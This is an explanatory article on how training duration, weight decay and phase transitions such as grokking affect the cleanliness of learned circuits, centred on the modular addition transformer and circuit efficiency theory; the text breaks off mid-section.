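# How training duration, weight decay and phase transitions affect the cleanliness of learned circuits

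## Circuits, weight decay and what "clean" means

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a long list of numbers, called its weights. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples, measures its error (the loss) and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, repeating this thousands or millions of times. People choose this procedure, but not the method the network learns for doing the task, and most tasks can be done in several ways. A network that adds numbers correctly on its training examples may have learned a general procedure for addition, stored the answers one by one, or done some of each.

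Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out which method a network uses by examining its weights and internal activity. This is much easier when the method is compact and separate from everything else in the network, so they want to know what kinds of training produce such networks. Developers can train for longer or apply stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Some networks also change abruptly partway through training, and a simpler mechanism sometimes remains afterwards. Whether any of this reliably produces cleaner internals, in toy networks or in large language models, depends a good deal on what "clean" means.

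### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information between token positions. It usually also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a set of units called neurons that transforms the vector at each position separately. Finally, an unembedding converts the last vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

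Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the layers as communicating through a residual stream. This is a running vector at each position, to which every head and every MLP adds its output. After any layer, the stream is a plain sum:

stream = embedding + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

Because the contributions add up, a researcher can remove one head's output from the sum without changing the other terms. Later layers then receive a different input, and the change in the final answer shows how much that answer depended on the head.

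### Circuits and how to test them

A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given behavior. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a subgraph whose nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, or smaller units inside them, and whose edges are the paths along which information flows. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) adds that a circuit should be the smallest subgraph that still reproduces the behavior.

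The standard way to test a proposed circuit is ablation, which means removing a component or replacing its activity with an average or with its value on another input. Replacement is often better, since the rest of the network may never receive an output of zero from that component in normal use. For example, in one task used by Tigges and colleagues, a language model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers run the model on this sentence, but for every connection outside the proposed circuit they substitute the activity from a second sentence, in which Mary gives the drink and "John" is the right answer. If the model still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", the circuit alone is enough to produce the behavior.

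That is a test of sufficiency. A test of necessity ablates the circuit, keeps everything else, and measures how much performance drops. Suppose the full model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John". If the lead is 3.2 points with only the circuit intact, the circuit's sufficiency is 3.2/4, or 80%. If the lead is 1 point with the circuit ablated, its necessity is 1 − 1/4, or 75%.

The two tests can disagree when a network has more than one way of getting the answer. Suppose a network has both a general procedure for addition and a memorizing component, which stores the answers to particular training examples and does not help on new ones. On the training examples, either part may be sufficient, and then neither is necessary, because ablating one leaves the other to supply the answer. Only examples from outside the training set can distinguish the two parts. Barez and colleagues report that real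 circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variance in the behavior.

### Grokking, and two kinds of abruptness

Interest in how training time affects a network's internals owes much to *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which trained small transformers to fill in the blanks of arithmetic tables. In the best-known run, the task was division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96, as hours do on a clock. The network saw half of the table, and each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show the order of the numbers. Within 1,000 training steps, the network had almost perfect accuracy on the half it saw. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and its accuracy there came close to perfect only after nearly a million.

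Power and colleagues coined the term "grokking" for generalization that comes long after a network has fitted its training data. They found it typical when the training set was close to the smallest that allowed the network to generalize at all. With more data, training and test accuracy tended to rise together. On a related task, the multiplication table of a group of permutations, cutting the training data by one percentage point increased the median training time needed to generalize by 40–50% when the network trained on between a quarter and a third of the table.

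Weight decay also made a large difference, more than halving the number of examples the network needed on the permutation task compared with most of the other changes the researchers tried. But grokking can occur without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in the million-step run, to emphasize how late generalization can begin.

Later work showed that grokking is not tied to one kind of network or data. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which have no attention heads or layers to form a circuit. Researchers therefore have to inspect the network itself to tell whether a circuit has appeared or been cleaned up, because a late jump in accuracy is not enough evidence.

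A phase transition is any abrupt change in a network's behavior or structure over a short span of training. A steady change in structure can produce a sudden change in accuracy, because an answer counts as correct only when it outscores every wrong one. Suppose leftover memorization gives a wrong answer a score of 5 on a new example, while a growing general mechanism gives the right answer a score of 1, then 2, then 3. Accuracy on that example stays at zero until the right answer's score passes 5, then jumps to one, even though the mechanism has grown steadily throughout.

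*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports roughly this pattern in a small transformer trained on modular addition. The model's general mechanism grew gradually and was largely in place before test accuracy rose sharply. The paper divides training into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup, and tracks the mechanism's growth with progress measures, which change smoothly before and during an abrupt change in performance. In other transitions, the structure itself seems to change abruptly. For example, induction heads form within a narrow window of training. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

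Researchers usually decode the finished network first, derive a progress measure from what they found, and then apply it to checkpoints, the saved copies of the model from earlier in training. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence for internal early-warning signs is retrospective in this way. A measure built from the final circuit can show when that circuit grew, but it may be of little use for detecting mechanisms that formed and disappeared before it.

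### What weight decay does to a weight

Most of the experiments use an optimizer called AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced as a correction to an earlier method, Adam. Adam rescales each weight's gradient (the direction and steepness of the change that would lower the loss) according to how large that weight's gradients have been in the past. Software libraries commonly added weight decay to Adam by penalizing large weights in the loss. The penalty then went through the same rescaling, with the result that weights with large gradients shrank proportionally less than others. AdamW takes the shrinking out of the loss and applies it to the weights directly:

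θ ← θ − η·u − ηλθ

Here θ is a weight, u is the rescaled gradient step, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay coefficient. If a weight receives no gradient, u is zero and the update reduces to

θ ← (1 − ηλ)·θ

so after T steps a fraction (1 − ηλ)^T of the weight remains, which is close to e^(−ηλT).

Nanda and colleagues used η = 0.001 and λ = 1. With those settings, an idle weight loses 0.1% of its value at each step, halves about every 700 steps, and after 10,000 steps has less than a twenty-thousandth of its original size. Weights in language models decay far more slowly. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes λ = 0.1 as a kind of default for pretraining. With η = 0.0003, chosen here for illustration, an idle weight would need about 23,000 steps to halve.

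The formula implies that training time and weight decay are partly interchangeable. For an idle weight, only the product ηλT matters, so doubling the length of training has almost the same effect as doubling λ. An experiment that varies one and holds the other fixed therefore still varies the total amount of decay. The formula also implies that decay shrinks every weight by the same proportion, whether or not the weight is useful. A weight settles at a nonzero value only where the gradient step cancels the decay, that is, where −u = λθ. Any selectivity must therefore come from the loss, which supports some weights and not others.

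Papers use different conventions for λ, so comparing its values between them needs some care. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) explains that PyTorch multiplies the decay by the learning rate, as in the formula above. Loshchilov and Hutter's original version does not multiply it by the base learning rate. Under their convention, with no further scheduling, λ = 1 would erase every weight's previous value in a single step.

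### Five measures of cleanliness

Cleanliness loosely means how small, separate and readable a circuit is. The evidence is based on at least five different measures of it.

Circuit size is the most direct measure of cleanliness. Tigges and colleagues scored every connection in a model by its estimated importance to a task, then searched for the smallest set of top-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. Circuit sizes are comparable only at the same performance threshold, and the choice of threshold can change which network counts as cleaner. If network A needs 50 connections to reach 80% and 5,000 to reach 95%, while network B needs 100 and 200, then A is cleaner at 80% and B is cleaner at 95%.

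Residue is how much the network outside the circuit still affects the output. One way to measure it is to delete the circuit and compute the network's loss on its training data, which Nanda and colleagues call the excluded loss. If this loss is low, other components must be producing the answers, probably by having memorized the training data. As these memorizing components fade, deleting the circuit raises the loss more.

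Sparsity asks whether a few large entries carry most of the total in a set of weights or activations. A common measure is the Gini coefficient, better known from studies of income inequality. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, compared fifteen measures against six desirable properties, and only this one had all six. With N entries sorted from smallest to largest, c₁ to c_N, it is

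G = 1 − 2 · Σₖ (cₖ / total) · (N − k + ½) / N

For (1, 1, 1, 1), each entry holds a quarter of the total, so the sum is ½ and G = 0. For (4, 0, 0, 0), only the last term is nonzero. It equals ⅛, so G = 0.75, the highest possible value for four entries.

Multiplying every entry by the same number leaves G unchanged. For example, four weights of sizes (4, 1, 1, 1) have a G of about 0.32, and if weight decay halves all of them, G is still 0.32. If the loss keeps the large weight at 4 while the others halve, G rises to about 0.48. Weight decay therefore makes a network sparser by this measure only when the loss keeps some weights from shrinking but not others.

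Sparsity also depends on the basis, the coordinates used to write the numbers down. A pure wave sampled at a hundred points looks dense as a list of a hundred values, but a single frequency describes it. Nanda and colleagues could measure sparsity by frequency because they already knew that their network computes with waves. For most networks, nobody knows the right basis. Rank, the number of independent directions a matrix uses, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the choice of axes. In practice, researchers leave out directions with negligible strength when they count.

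Linear readability is how well a linear classifier or regression, called a probe, can read a quantity from a network's internal activity after training. Han and colleagues, for example, trained probes to tell positive from negative movie reviews using a language model's internal vectors. High accuracy shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the model uses it. Tigges and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer circuits, which must pass a causal test.

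*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature, roughly a property of the input, as a direction in the space of a network's activity. Two features fit in two dimensions at right angles without interfering with each other. Five features can share the same two dimensions if they point to the corners of a pentagon, but neighboring directions are then only 72 degrees apart, and a fully active feature registers at about 31% of full strength along its neighbor's direction. This feature overlap, which comes from representing more features than there are dimensions, is called superposition. It is one explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. In large language models it remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and such neurons can arise without it.

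These measures can move in different directions, so calling one network "cleaner" than another means little without specifying the measure. Suppose a layer carries ten features in ten dimensions, all at right angles. If further training compresses the layer's activity into five dimensions and all ten features survive, the layer is cleaner by rank, which has halved, but less clean by overlap, because the features now overlap considerably. A probe might still read all ten easily, since overlapping features can remain linear. Even a single measure can differ between parts of the same model. When Han and colleagues raised weight decay to 1.0 in a one-billion-parameter language model, the matrices that determine where attention heads attend lost about half their rank, while those that determine what the heads copy stayed close to full rank.

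## Modular addition, where each phase can be measured

Researchers can tell much more easily whether a circuit is getting cleaner when they already know what the circuit is, but for most networks they don't. The main exception is the small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 and decoded almost completely.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them, or about 3,830. It had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Each input had the form "a b =", and the network gave its answer at the equals sign. Training ran for 40,000 epochs using AdamW with weight decay λ = 1. Each training step used all of the training data, so one epoch was one step. The network fitted its training pairs early, but its test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

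### Addition by rotation

The network adds numbers by turning them into rotations, like moving a hand around a clock face with 113 evenly spaced positions. To add a and b, the hand starts at 0 and moves a positions, then b more. If the total goes past 112, the hand wraps around, so it always ends at the sum modulo 113.

The network does this with several clocks at once, each running at its own speed. At frequency k, adding 1 turns the hand by an angle w = 2πk/113. For each frequency, the computation has four steps:

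1. The embedding converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give the position of the hand, and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these values together and combine the products, using two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute

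   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

4. The network adds up these cosines over all its frequencies, and the total is the logit for c.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, this happens only when c is the right answer.

The main network relies on five of the 56 distinct frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these its key frequencies. They trained four more networks from different random starting weights, and each used its own set of three or four frequencies.

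One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than the best wrong answer. For example, at frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 moves the hand 14 × 8 = 112 positions, one short of a full turn, so it scores almost as high as the right answer. At frequency 35, the same error puts the hand nearly opposite the correct position. The table shows the scores if all five frequencies have equal weight.

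| Frequency | Score of the right answer | Score of the answer wrong by 8 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.0015 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 1.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.181 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.014 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | 1.418 |
| All five | 5 | 1.395 | 3.605 |

With all five frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answer is off by 16 and scores about 2.4 lower than the right answer. To give the right answer's logit a lead of 10, the network would have to multiply its cosines by about 6,500 with frequency 14 alone, but only by a little over 4 with all five. Bigger multipliers generally need bigger weights, which weight decay penalizes.

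### Checking the algorithm

The network's weights match this account closely. The matrix from the MLP neurons to the logits is very close to rank 10, with one cosine direction and one sine direction for each key frequency. The rest makes up less than 0.55% of the matrix's overall size. Of the 512 neurons, 433 specialize in one frequency, meaning that a simple formula using waves of that frequency explains over 85% of the variation in each neuron's activity.

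Ablations provide stronger evidence. Test loss fell by half when Nanda and colleagues kept only those 10 directions of the MLP's activity. Deleting the 10 directions and keeping the rest raised the loss to 5.27, worse than random guessing (about 4.73). The circuit is therefore sparse, sufficient and necessary, which is rare in larger models.

Some details remain unexplained. Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier write-up of the same project, note that the embedding contains a sixth frequency that the neurons don't use. They also found a cluster of neurons that are always active, but could not identify why. Two of the four attention heads mainly amplify the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding so small that the network needs these heads to boost it. If so, weight decay shrank the embedding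 but added attention heads to the circuit.

### Following the circuit through training

To track the circuit, Nanda and colleagues wrote the network's logits as a sum of waves in a and b, which let them delete some frequencies and keep others. They used this to define two progress measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the key-frequency waves that depend on a + b remain, along with a constant. It is low when the circuit can solve the task by itself.
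- **Excluded loss** is the measure of residue described earlier, the training loss with the circuit deleted. Here that means deleting the key frequencies. Memorization should be spread over many frequencies, so losing five of them should do it little harm.

During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorizes the training data. Training loss and excluded loss fall together, which means the training answers do not yet depend on the key frequencies. Restricted loss and test loss stay high.

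Circuit formation lasts from epoch 1,400 to about epoch 9,400. Training and test loss barely change during this time, so training would probably look stalled from those two curves alone. But excluded loss rises, so the network is coming to depend on the key frequencies even for pairs it has already memorized. Restricted loss starts to fall. The sum of the squared weights also falls, which is why the researchers think weight decay drives this phase.

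Cleanup runs from epoch 9,400 to about epoch 14,000. Test loss suddenly drops, restricted loss keeps falling and excluded loss levels off. The sum of squared weights falls sharply. The Gini coefficient of the frequency strengths rises steeply in both the embedding and the matrix that leads to the logits. So the weights concentrate on a few frequencies mostly during cleanup, after the circuit has formed.

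The circuit therefore exists well before test accuracy jumps. Keeping only the key frequencies partway through training improved accuracy, because the circuit could already handle many unseen pairs that the full network, with its leftover memorization, got wrong. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends this work to other mathematical groups, places the jump at the point where the general algorithm becomes strong enough to compete with the memorized one.

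The phases overlap more than their names suggest. Excluded loss rises throughout circuit formation, so the network is already relying less on memorization before cleanup begins. In the discussion below the earlier write-up, Nanda suggests that the network weakens its memorizing weights while it strengthens the circuit, but adds that he had not investigated this enough to be confident.

The other four networks differed only in their random starting point and went through the same phases. All five had finished memorizing by around epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup happened at different times in each. After the same number of epochs, one network may therefore have finished cleanup while another has not started it.

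Both measures use frequencies that the researchers found in the finished network. They also tried a version that doesn't require knowing these frequencies, taking the highest excluded loss across all 56. Its curves looked similar, but it still relies on knowing that the network computes with waves.

### Changing the weight decay and the data

Without weight decay, the network did not grok in these experiments. Its excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit did not form. The network might have grokked in a longer run, since Power and colleagues saw a different transformer generalize without weight decay after hundreds of thousands of steps.

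Stronger weight decay made grokking happen earlier. It seems to have taken an average of about 20,000 epochs at λ = 0.3, between 5,000 and 10,000 at λ = 1, and 3,000 at λ = 3. (The paper's appendix swaps the 20,000 and 3,000 figures, but this is probably an error because it contradicts the paper's own description and plots.) Multiplying λ by the number of epochs gives roughly 6,000, 5,000–10,000 and 9,000. These are similar enough to suggest that the total amount of decay matters more than either λ or training time alone, at least within this range.

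The right amount of weight decay depends on the task. For addition modulo 53, networks with λ = 1 never generalized, while networks with λ = 5 did. Nanda and colleagues suspect that a smaller addition table is easier to memorize, so networks need stronger weight decay to favor the general solution.

The amount of data mattered too. The networks grokked when they trained on 30–50% of all pairs. With 10% or 20%, they had still not generalized after 40,000 epochs, and with 60% or more, they generalized right away. The networks that generalized right away learned the same algorithm as those that grokked. Their Gini coefficients for the matrix leading to the logits were between 0.80 and 0.91, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for networks that trained on 50% and 40% of the pairs. These figures come from one network per setting, so the differences may not mean much, but they show that a network can learn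 a sparse circuit without a long period of memorization first.

Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also produced grokking when the probability of switching off each neuron was 0.2 or 0.5. At 0.5, the networks reached essentially perfect test accuracy, but the Gini coefficients of their embeddings were only 0.20–0.26, compared with 0.62–0.80 for the one-layer networks trained with weight decay on 40–90% of the data. So two networks can be equally accurate on the same task and differ greatly in how sparse they are. The researchers suggest that dropout forces a network to keep redundant copies of what it needs, and that the dropout networks may also have needed more training.

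ℓ1 regularization, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights, never produced grokking, even though it is a standard way to make weights sparse. Nanda and colleagues speculate that the penalty encourages sparsity across neurons, while the rotation algorithm is sparse across frequencies and needs many neurons.

### What cleanup leaves behind

Measured by residue, cleanup is still incomplete after 40,000 epochs. Deleting every frequency except the five key ones reduces the network's test loss by about 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. In the other four networks, the same ablation cuts the loss by between 70% and 74%. Most of the trained network's small error therefore comes from activity outside the key frequencies, though it already answers every pair correctly.

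More training with the same settings probably wouldn't remove the residue. With this learning rate and weight decay, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks by a factor of more than 100 billion between epoch 14,000 and epoch 40,000, so the residue can't be old memorized answers left in unused weights. Either the training loss still maintains it, or the circuit's own weights produce it as a side effect.

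At least some of the error seems to come from an imprecise circuit rather than leftover memorization. The attention heads can only approximate the multiplication that the algorithm requires, because their response to the input is slightly curved. When Nanda and colleagues replaced this response with a straight line, test loss fell by 12%.

Longer training can change the mechanism again. Nanda and Lieberum continued the main run to epoch 50,000 and saw a second, much smaller transition around epoch 43,000. The network began to pay significant attention to the equals sign, which it had previously ignored. Training loss and restricted loss fell, but test loss rose. They did not investigate why, and they based their analysis on the network before this change.

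### Rank falls after the network generalizes

Rank gives another view of the transition. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained almost the same transformer on addition modulo 97, with λ = 1 and 30 different random seeds. They tracked effective rank, which counts the independent directions in a matrix but gives less weight to weak ones:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

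Here pᵢ is the strength of direction i (its singular value) as a share of the total. The effective rank is 10 for a matrix with ten equally strong directions and close to 1 if one direction dominates.

All 30 networks memorized their training data within 250 steps, and 29 later generalized. Those 29 first reached 95% test accuracy, which Mehendale and Chopra call the onset of grokking, between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank of the matrix that feeds the MLP fell fastest about 900 steps after the onset, whether the onset came early or late. The rank usually started falling after test accuracy had begun to rise but before the onset.

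Effective rank can also fall without the circuit becoming cleaner. In the first 4,000 steps of these runs, long before any network generalized, the effective rank of the same matrix dropped to about 60% of its starting value. This happened because random starting weights are spread over every direction, and weight decay was erasing them. A researcher who compared only the start and end of training would attribute this early drop to a cleaner circuit. Mehendale and Chopra therefore measured the fall from step 4,000 onward. It was about 60% in the networks that grokked and 15–23% in seven that memorized without generalizing. Six of those seven had weaker weight decay, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate grokking, but the seventh had λ = 1 and its rank fell by only 15%.

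They also counted how many directions of each matrix the network needed to keep its outputs within 10% of their original values. It needed 27–53, depending on the matrix, three thousand steps before the onset, and 9–14 three thousand steps after. The finished embedding concentrates on about four frequencies, each of which takes two directions, so the algorithm should need around eight.

The timing of these changes supports the earlier account of the phases. On average, restricted loss had fallen halfway about 2,000 steps before the onset, as the circuit formed. Excluded loss had risen halfway about 1,000 steps before the onset. In three of the four matrices, the number of necessary directions had fallen halfway at around the same time.

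Imposing low rank from the start should help a network generalize if low rank is the cause, but Mehendale and Chopra found that it didn't help. They capped a matrix's rank by writing it as a product of two thinner ones. Because this split changes the speed of learning even when it doesn't limit the rank, they compared the capped networks with a split version at full rank. For the matrix that feeds the MLP, the full-rank networks reached the onset after about 14,100 steps on average, and those capped at 32 directions took almost the same time, 14,350 steps. With caps of 24 and 16, the onset came later, at around 16,300–16,400 steps, and some networks failed to generalize, even though the finished circuit needs only about 13 directions. Capping the embedding was worse and prevented 15 of 20 networks from grokking.

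Each cap had only five seeds and the timings varied widely, so the experiment could have missed small effects. Still, it showed no sign that low rank speeds up grokking. The researchers conclude that low rank is a signature of grokking rather than its cause. The network may need spare directions while the circuit forms, even if it can work without them later.

An increase in sparsity across frequencies does not, on its own, reliably indicate that a circuit is about to take over. The embeddings became more concentrated on particular frequencies before the onset, but this also happened in all seven networks that never generalized.

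### Other networks on the same task

Not every network that learns modular addition becomes low-rank. Mehendale and Chopra also trained a simple MLP with no attention heads, using squared-error loss. It reached 100% test accuracy, but its outputs depended on at least 122 of 128 directions both before and after it generalized, and it used most of the available frequencies. The number of directions needed to preserve accuracy fell from about 110 to 65 because the margins of the correct answers grew, so the network could lose more directions before any answer changed. Checking only accuracy would have wrongly suggested that the network had become much simpler.

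In a version of this MLP that used the same type of loss as the transformer, raising weight decay (λ) from 0.01 to 0.1 brought the onset of generalization forward from about step 10,100 to step 2,300. Unexpectedly, it also left the network less clean as measured by rank, with 118 directions needed at the end of training instead of 70. The most likely reason is that rank falls late in these MLPs because a few directions grow much stronger than the rest, and weight decay restrains that growth.

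The delay between generalizing and compressing can also be much longer than in the transformer. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) measured it in small MLPs that learned addition and multiplication modulo 59. The typical delay was 17,000–18,000 steps, about as long as the networks had taken to generalize. Stopping training as soon as test accuracy is high could therefore mean studying a network before most of its compression has happened.

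Even transformers don't always learn the same method for modular addition. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two algorithms that researchers have found in them: "Clock", which works like the rotations above, and the less familiar "Pizza". Both arrange the numbers in circles, so finding circles in an embedding is not enough to show which algorithm the rest of the network uses.

### From one circuit to larger models

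Barez and colleagues consider grokking the most complete demonstration of progress measures so far. It is strong evidence that a circuit can grow while ordinary performance curves are flat, and that a network can later lose much of what it memorized. But Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to decode one circuit in a network with only one task. Their measures are specific to that task, and they have no general way to predict when a transition will occur.

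Larger models contain many circuits, which probably form at different times. Some may be in cleanup while others have hardly started to form, and an average over the whole network could hide both. Nanda and Lieberum speculate that the smooth loss curves of large models may be the sum of many small, abrupt transitions.

Another important difference is how often training repeats the same data. Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers on several other tasks, including five-digit addition. A network trained repeatedly on only 700 examples memorized them first and generalized later. When a network was trained on new examples at every step, its loss still dropped abruptly as it learned each digit, but training and test loss fell together and there was no grokking. Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times. They can still memorize some of it,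 but for many of their abilities, they may never memorize a large number of answers that weight decay could later remove.

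## Why weight decay favors the more efficient circuit

In the modular addition network, training strengthened the rotation circuit and weakened the memorizing component, although both could answer the training examples. Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same proportion, so it cannot target memorization directly. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argued that the rotation circuit prevails because it produces larger outputs with the same amount of weight.

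### Efficiency

The paper calls a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from weights with a small norm. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, larger logits still lower the training loss by making the answers more confident, so the gradient pushes each circuit's weights up while weight decay pushes them down. In an efficient circuit, a small increase in weight gives a large increase in the logits, so the two forces balance at a higher output. For example, suppose memorization needs a norm of 10 to give right answers a logit of 10, while the general circuit needs a norm of only 5. The network can then shrink its weights without losing confidence by relying more on the general circuit.

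Efficiency alone doesn't explain why generalization comes late. The network must also learn the general circuit more slowly than it memorizes. Varma and colleagues tested this with a simulation of two fixed lookup tables. The general table was right on all examples, while the memorizing table was right on the training examples but confidently wrong on the test examples. Gradient descent adjusted only how much each table contributed. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, the memorizing table's contribution grew first, and the general table began to replace it around step 2,500. When the general table was less efficient, its contribution never grew. When both were learned equally fast, test loss fell along with training loss.

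The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks meet them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) provides some separate evidence about speed by measuring how long networks of different sizes took to memorize and to generalize. The size at which the two times were equal correlated with the size at which grokking began, although with a systematic offset.

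### A critical amount of data

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. A memorizing circuit has to store another answer for every new example, so it needs more weight to keep its logits equally high. The rotation circuit already handles new examples, so it needs no extra weight. Suppose each stored answer adds 0.05 to the memorizing circuit's squared norm, while the rotation circuit's squared norm is 50 regardless of the number of examples. Memorization is then more efficient below 1,000 examples and less efficient above. Varma and colleagues call this threshold the critical dataset size.

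They tested the idea on addition modulo 113, using a one-layer transformer similar to the one Nanda and colleagues decoded. To measure memorization alone, they trained networks on random answers. To measure the general circuit alone, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that the waves of the rotation algorithm made up more than 95% of the logits' size. To produce the same logit, the memorizing networks needed a larger weight norm as the dataset grew, but the general networks did not. However, efficiency varied considerably between random starting points, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than general ones.

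The theory also predicts that a network that has already generalized should go back to memorizing if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical number. The network already answers the remaining examples correctly, but memorizing them now requires a smaller weight norm than generalizing does. Varma and colleagues found that this does happen, and called it ungrokking. When they continued training on smaller and smaller datasets, final test accuracy dropped sharply from near-perfect to near zero. They also saw ungrokking on many of nine other arithmetic and group tasks. A clean circuit can therefore disappear if training continues on too few examples.

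The strength of weight decay barely affected where this drop occurred. The theory predicts this, because stronger decay increases the penalty on both circuits by the same factor. Stronger decay should help a network reach its final state sooner, but should not change which circuit it ends up with. This seems to conflict with the earlier result on addition modulo 53, where networks generalized with λ = 5 but never with λ = 1. The results are compatible if the λ = 1 networks would have generalized with more training. If they would never have generalized, the theory is incomplete for small tables.

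Near the critical size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient, a network might end up with a mixture of both and generalize only partially. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking, and they trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples to look for it. At least six showed it clearly at the end of training. Many others spent millions of epochs at middling accuracy before generalizing fully. In one run, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then reached 100% as the norm suddenly dropped. The researchers speculate that training had found a more efficient version of the general circuit.

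Semi-grokking is weaker evidence than ungrokking, because the theory allowed for either a mixture of circuits or a single dominant one. The experiments also show that the critical dataset size is not fixed. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks first trained on the full table kept about 70% with only 800–1,000. The starting point affects which circuits training finds, and therefore how much data is needed for the general circuit to dominate.

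The theory's biggest gap is that networks sometimes grok without weight decay, as in the million-step run by Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent also favors efficient circuits, though less strongly, and that weight decay adds to this effect. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that weight decay is unnecessary for grokking in the simpler models it analyzes, and that too much weight decay can keep a model from reaching the target accuracy.

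Long training without weight decay may also be less stable. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a small MLP on images of handwritten digits for about 10 million steps without weight decay. The network generalized late, but its test accuracy eventually fell to about 50% while its training accuracy stayed perfect. This was not ungrokking, because the training data had not changed. Adding weight decay reduced the drop.

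### A sparse subnetwork takes over

Varma and colleagues did not know how their networks memorized, so they could estimate the memorizing part only as whatever the rotation algorithm left unexplained. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) examined individual neurons instead. Each input was a list of 40 values, all either +1 or −1, and the right answer was the product of three of them. A network with a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons had to learn from 1,000 examples which three to multiply.

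The size of the circuit is the number of neurons left after removing those with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the network's predictions stay the same. Before the network generalized, its predictions depended on a large set of neurons. Afterwards, six neurons were enough in three runs and eight in the other two, so the network had become far cleaner by this measure.

This happened only partly because weight decay removed unneeded neurons. The neurons in the final circuit were about as large as the others until shortly before test accuracy jumped, and then they grew rapidly while the rest slowly shrank. The neurons most active during memorization grew slightly at first and then died out.

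The final circuit was small but not the smallest possible. Eight neurons can solve the task by each recognizing one of the eight combinations of the three values, and Merrill and colleagues worked out a version with six. They suspect that their networks use something similar, but their only evidence is that the neuron counts match. A four-neuron solution based on the sum of the three values also exists, but none of the five runs found it. Weight decay penalizes large weights rather than the number of neurons, so it won't necessarily lead to the fewest neurons.

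They also found that networks early in training do more than memorize. On modular addition, a transformer's accuracy on unseen pairs was above chance well before it grokked. This accuracy matched the share of unseen pairs, such as 5 + 3, whose reverse, 3 + 5, was in the training data. The network had apparently learned that order doesn't matter. On division, where order does matter, accuracy on unseen examples stayed near zero until the network grokked. This complicates the efficiency account, which explains the sharp jump in accuracy by assuming that there are no circuits between pure memorization and the full rule.

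### When the weaker circuit disappears

Efficiency explains why the general circuit ends up stronger, but not whether the memorizing component shrinks to nothing. A simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose a circuit with norm P contributes an output of

o = e · P^κ

where e is its efficiency and κ describes how fast its output grows with its weights. In a plain ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^κ, so κ is roughly the number of layers that the signal passes through. (A ReLU passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero.)

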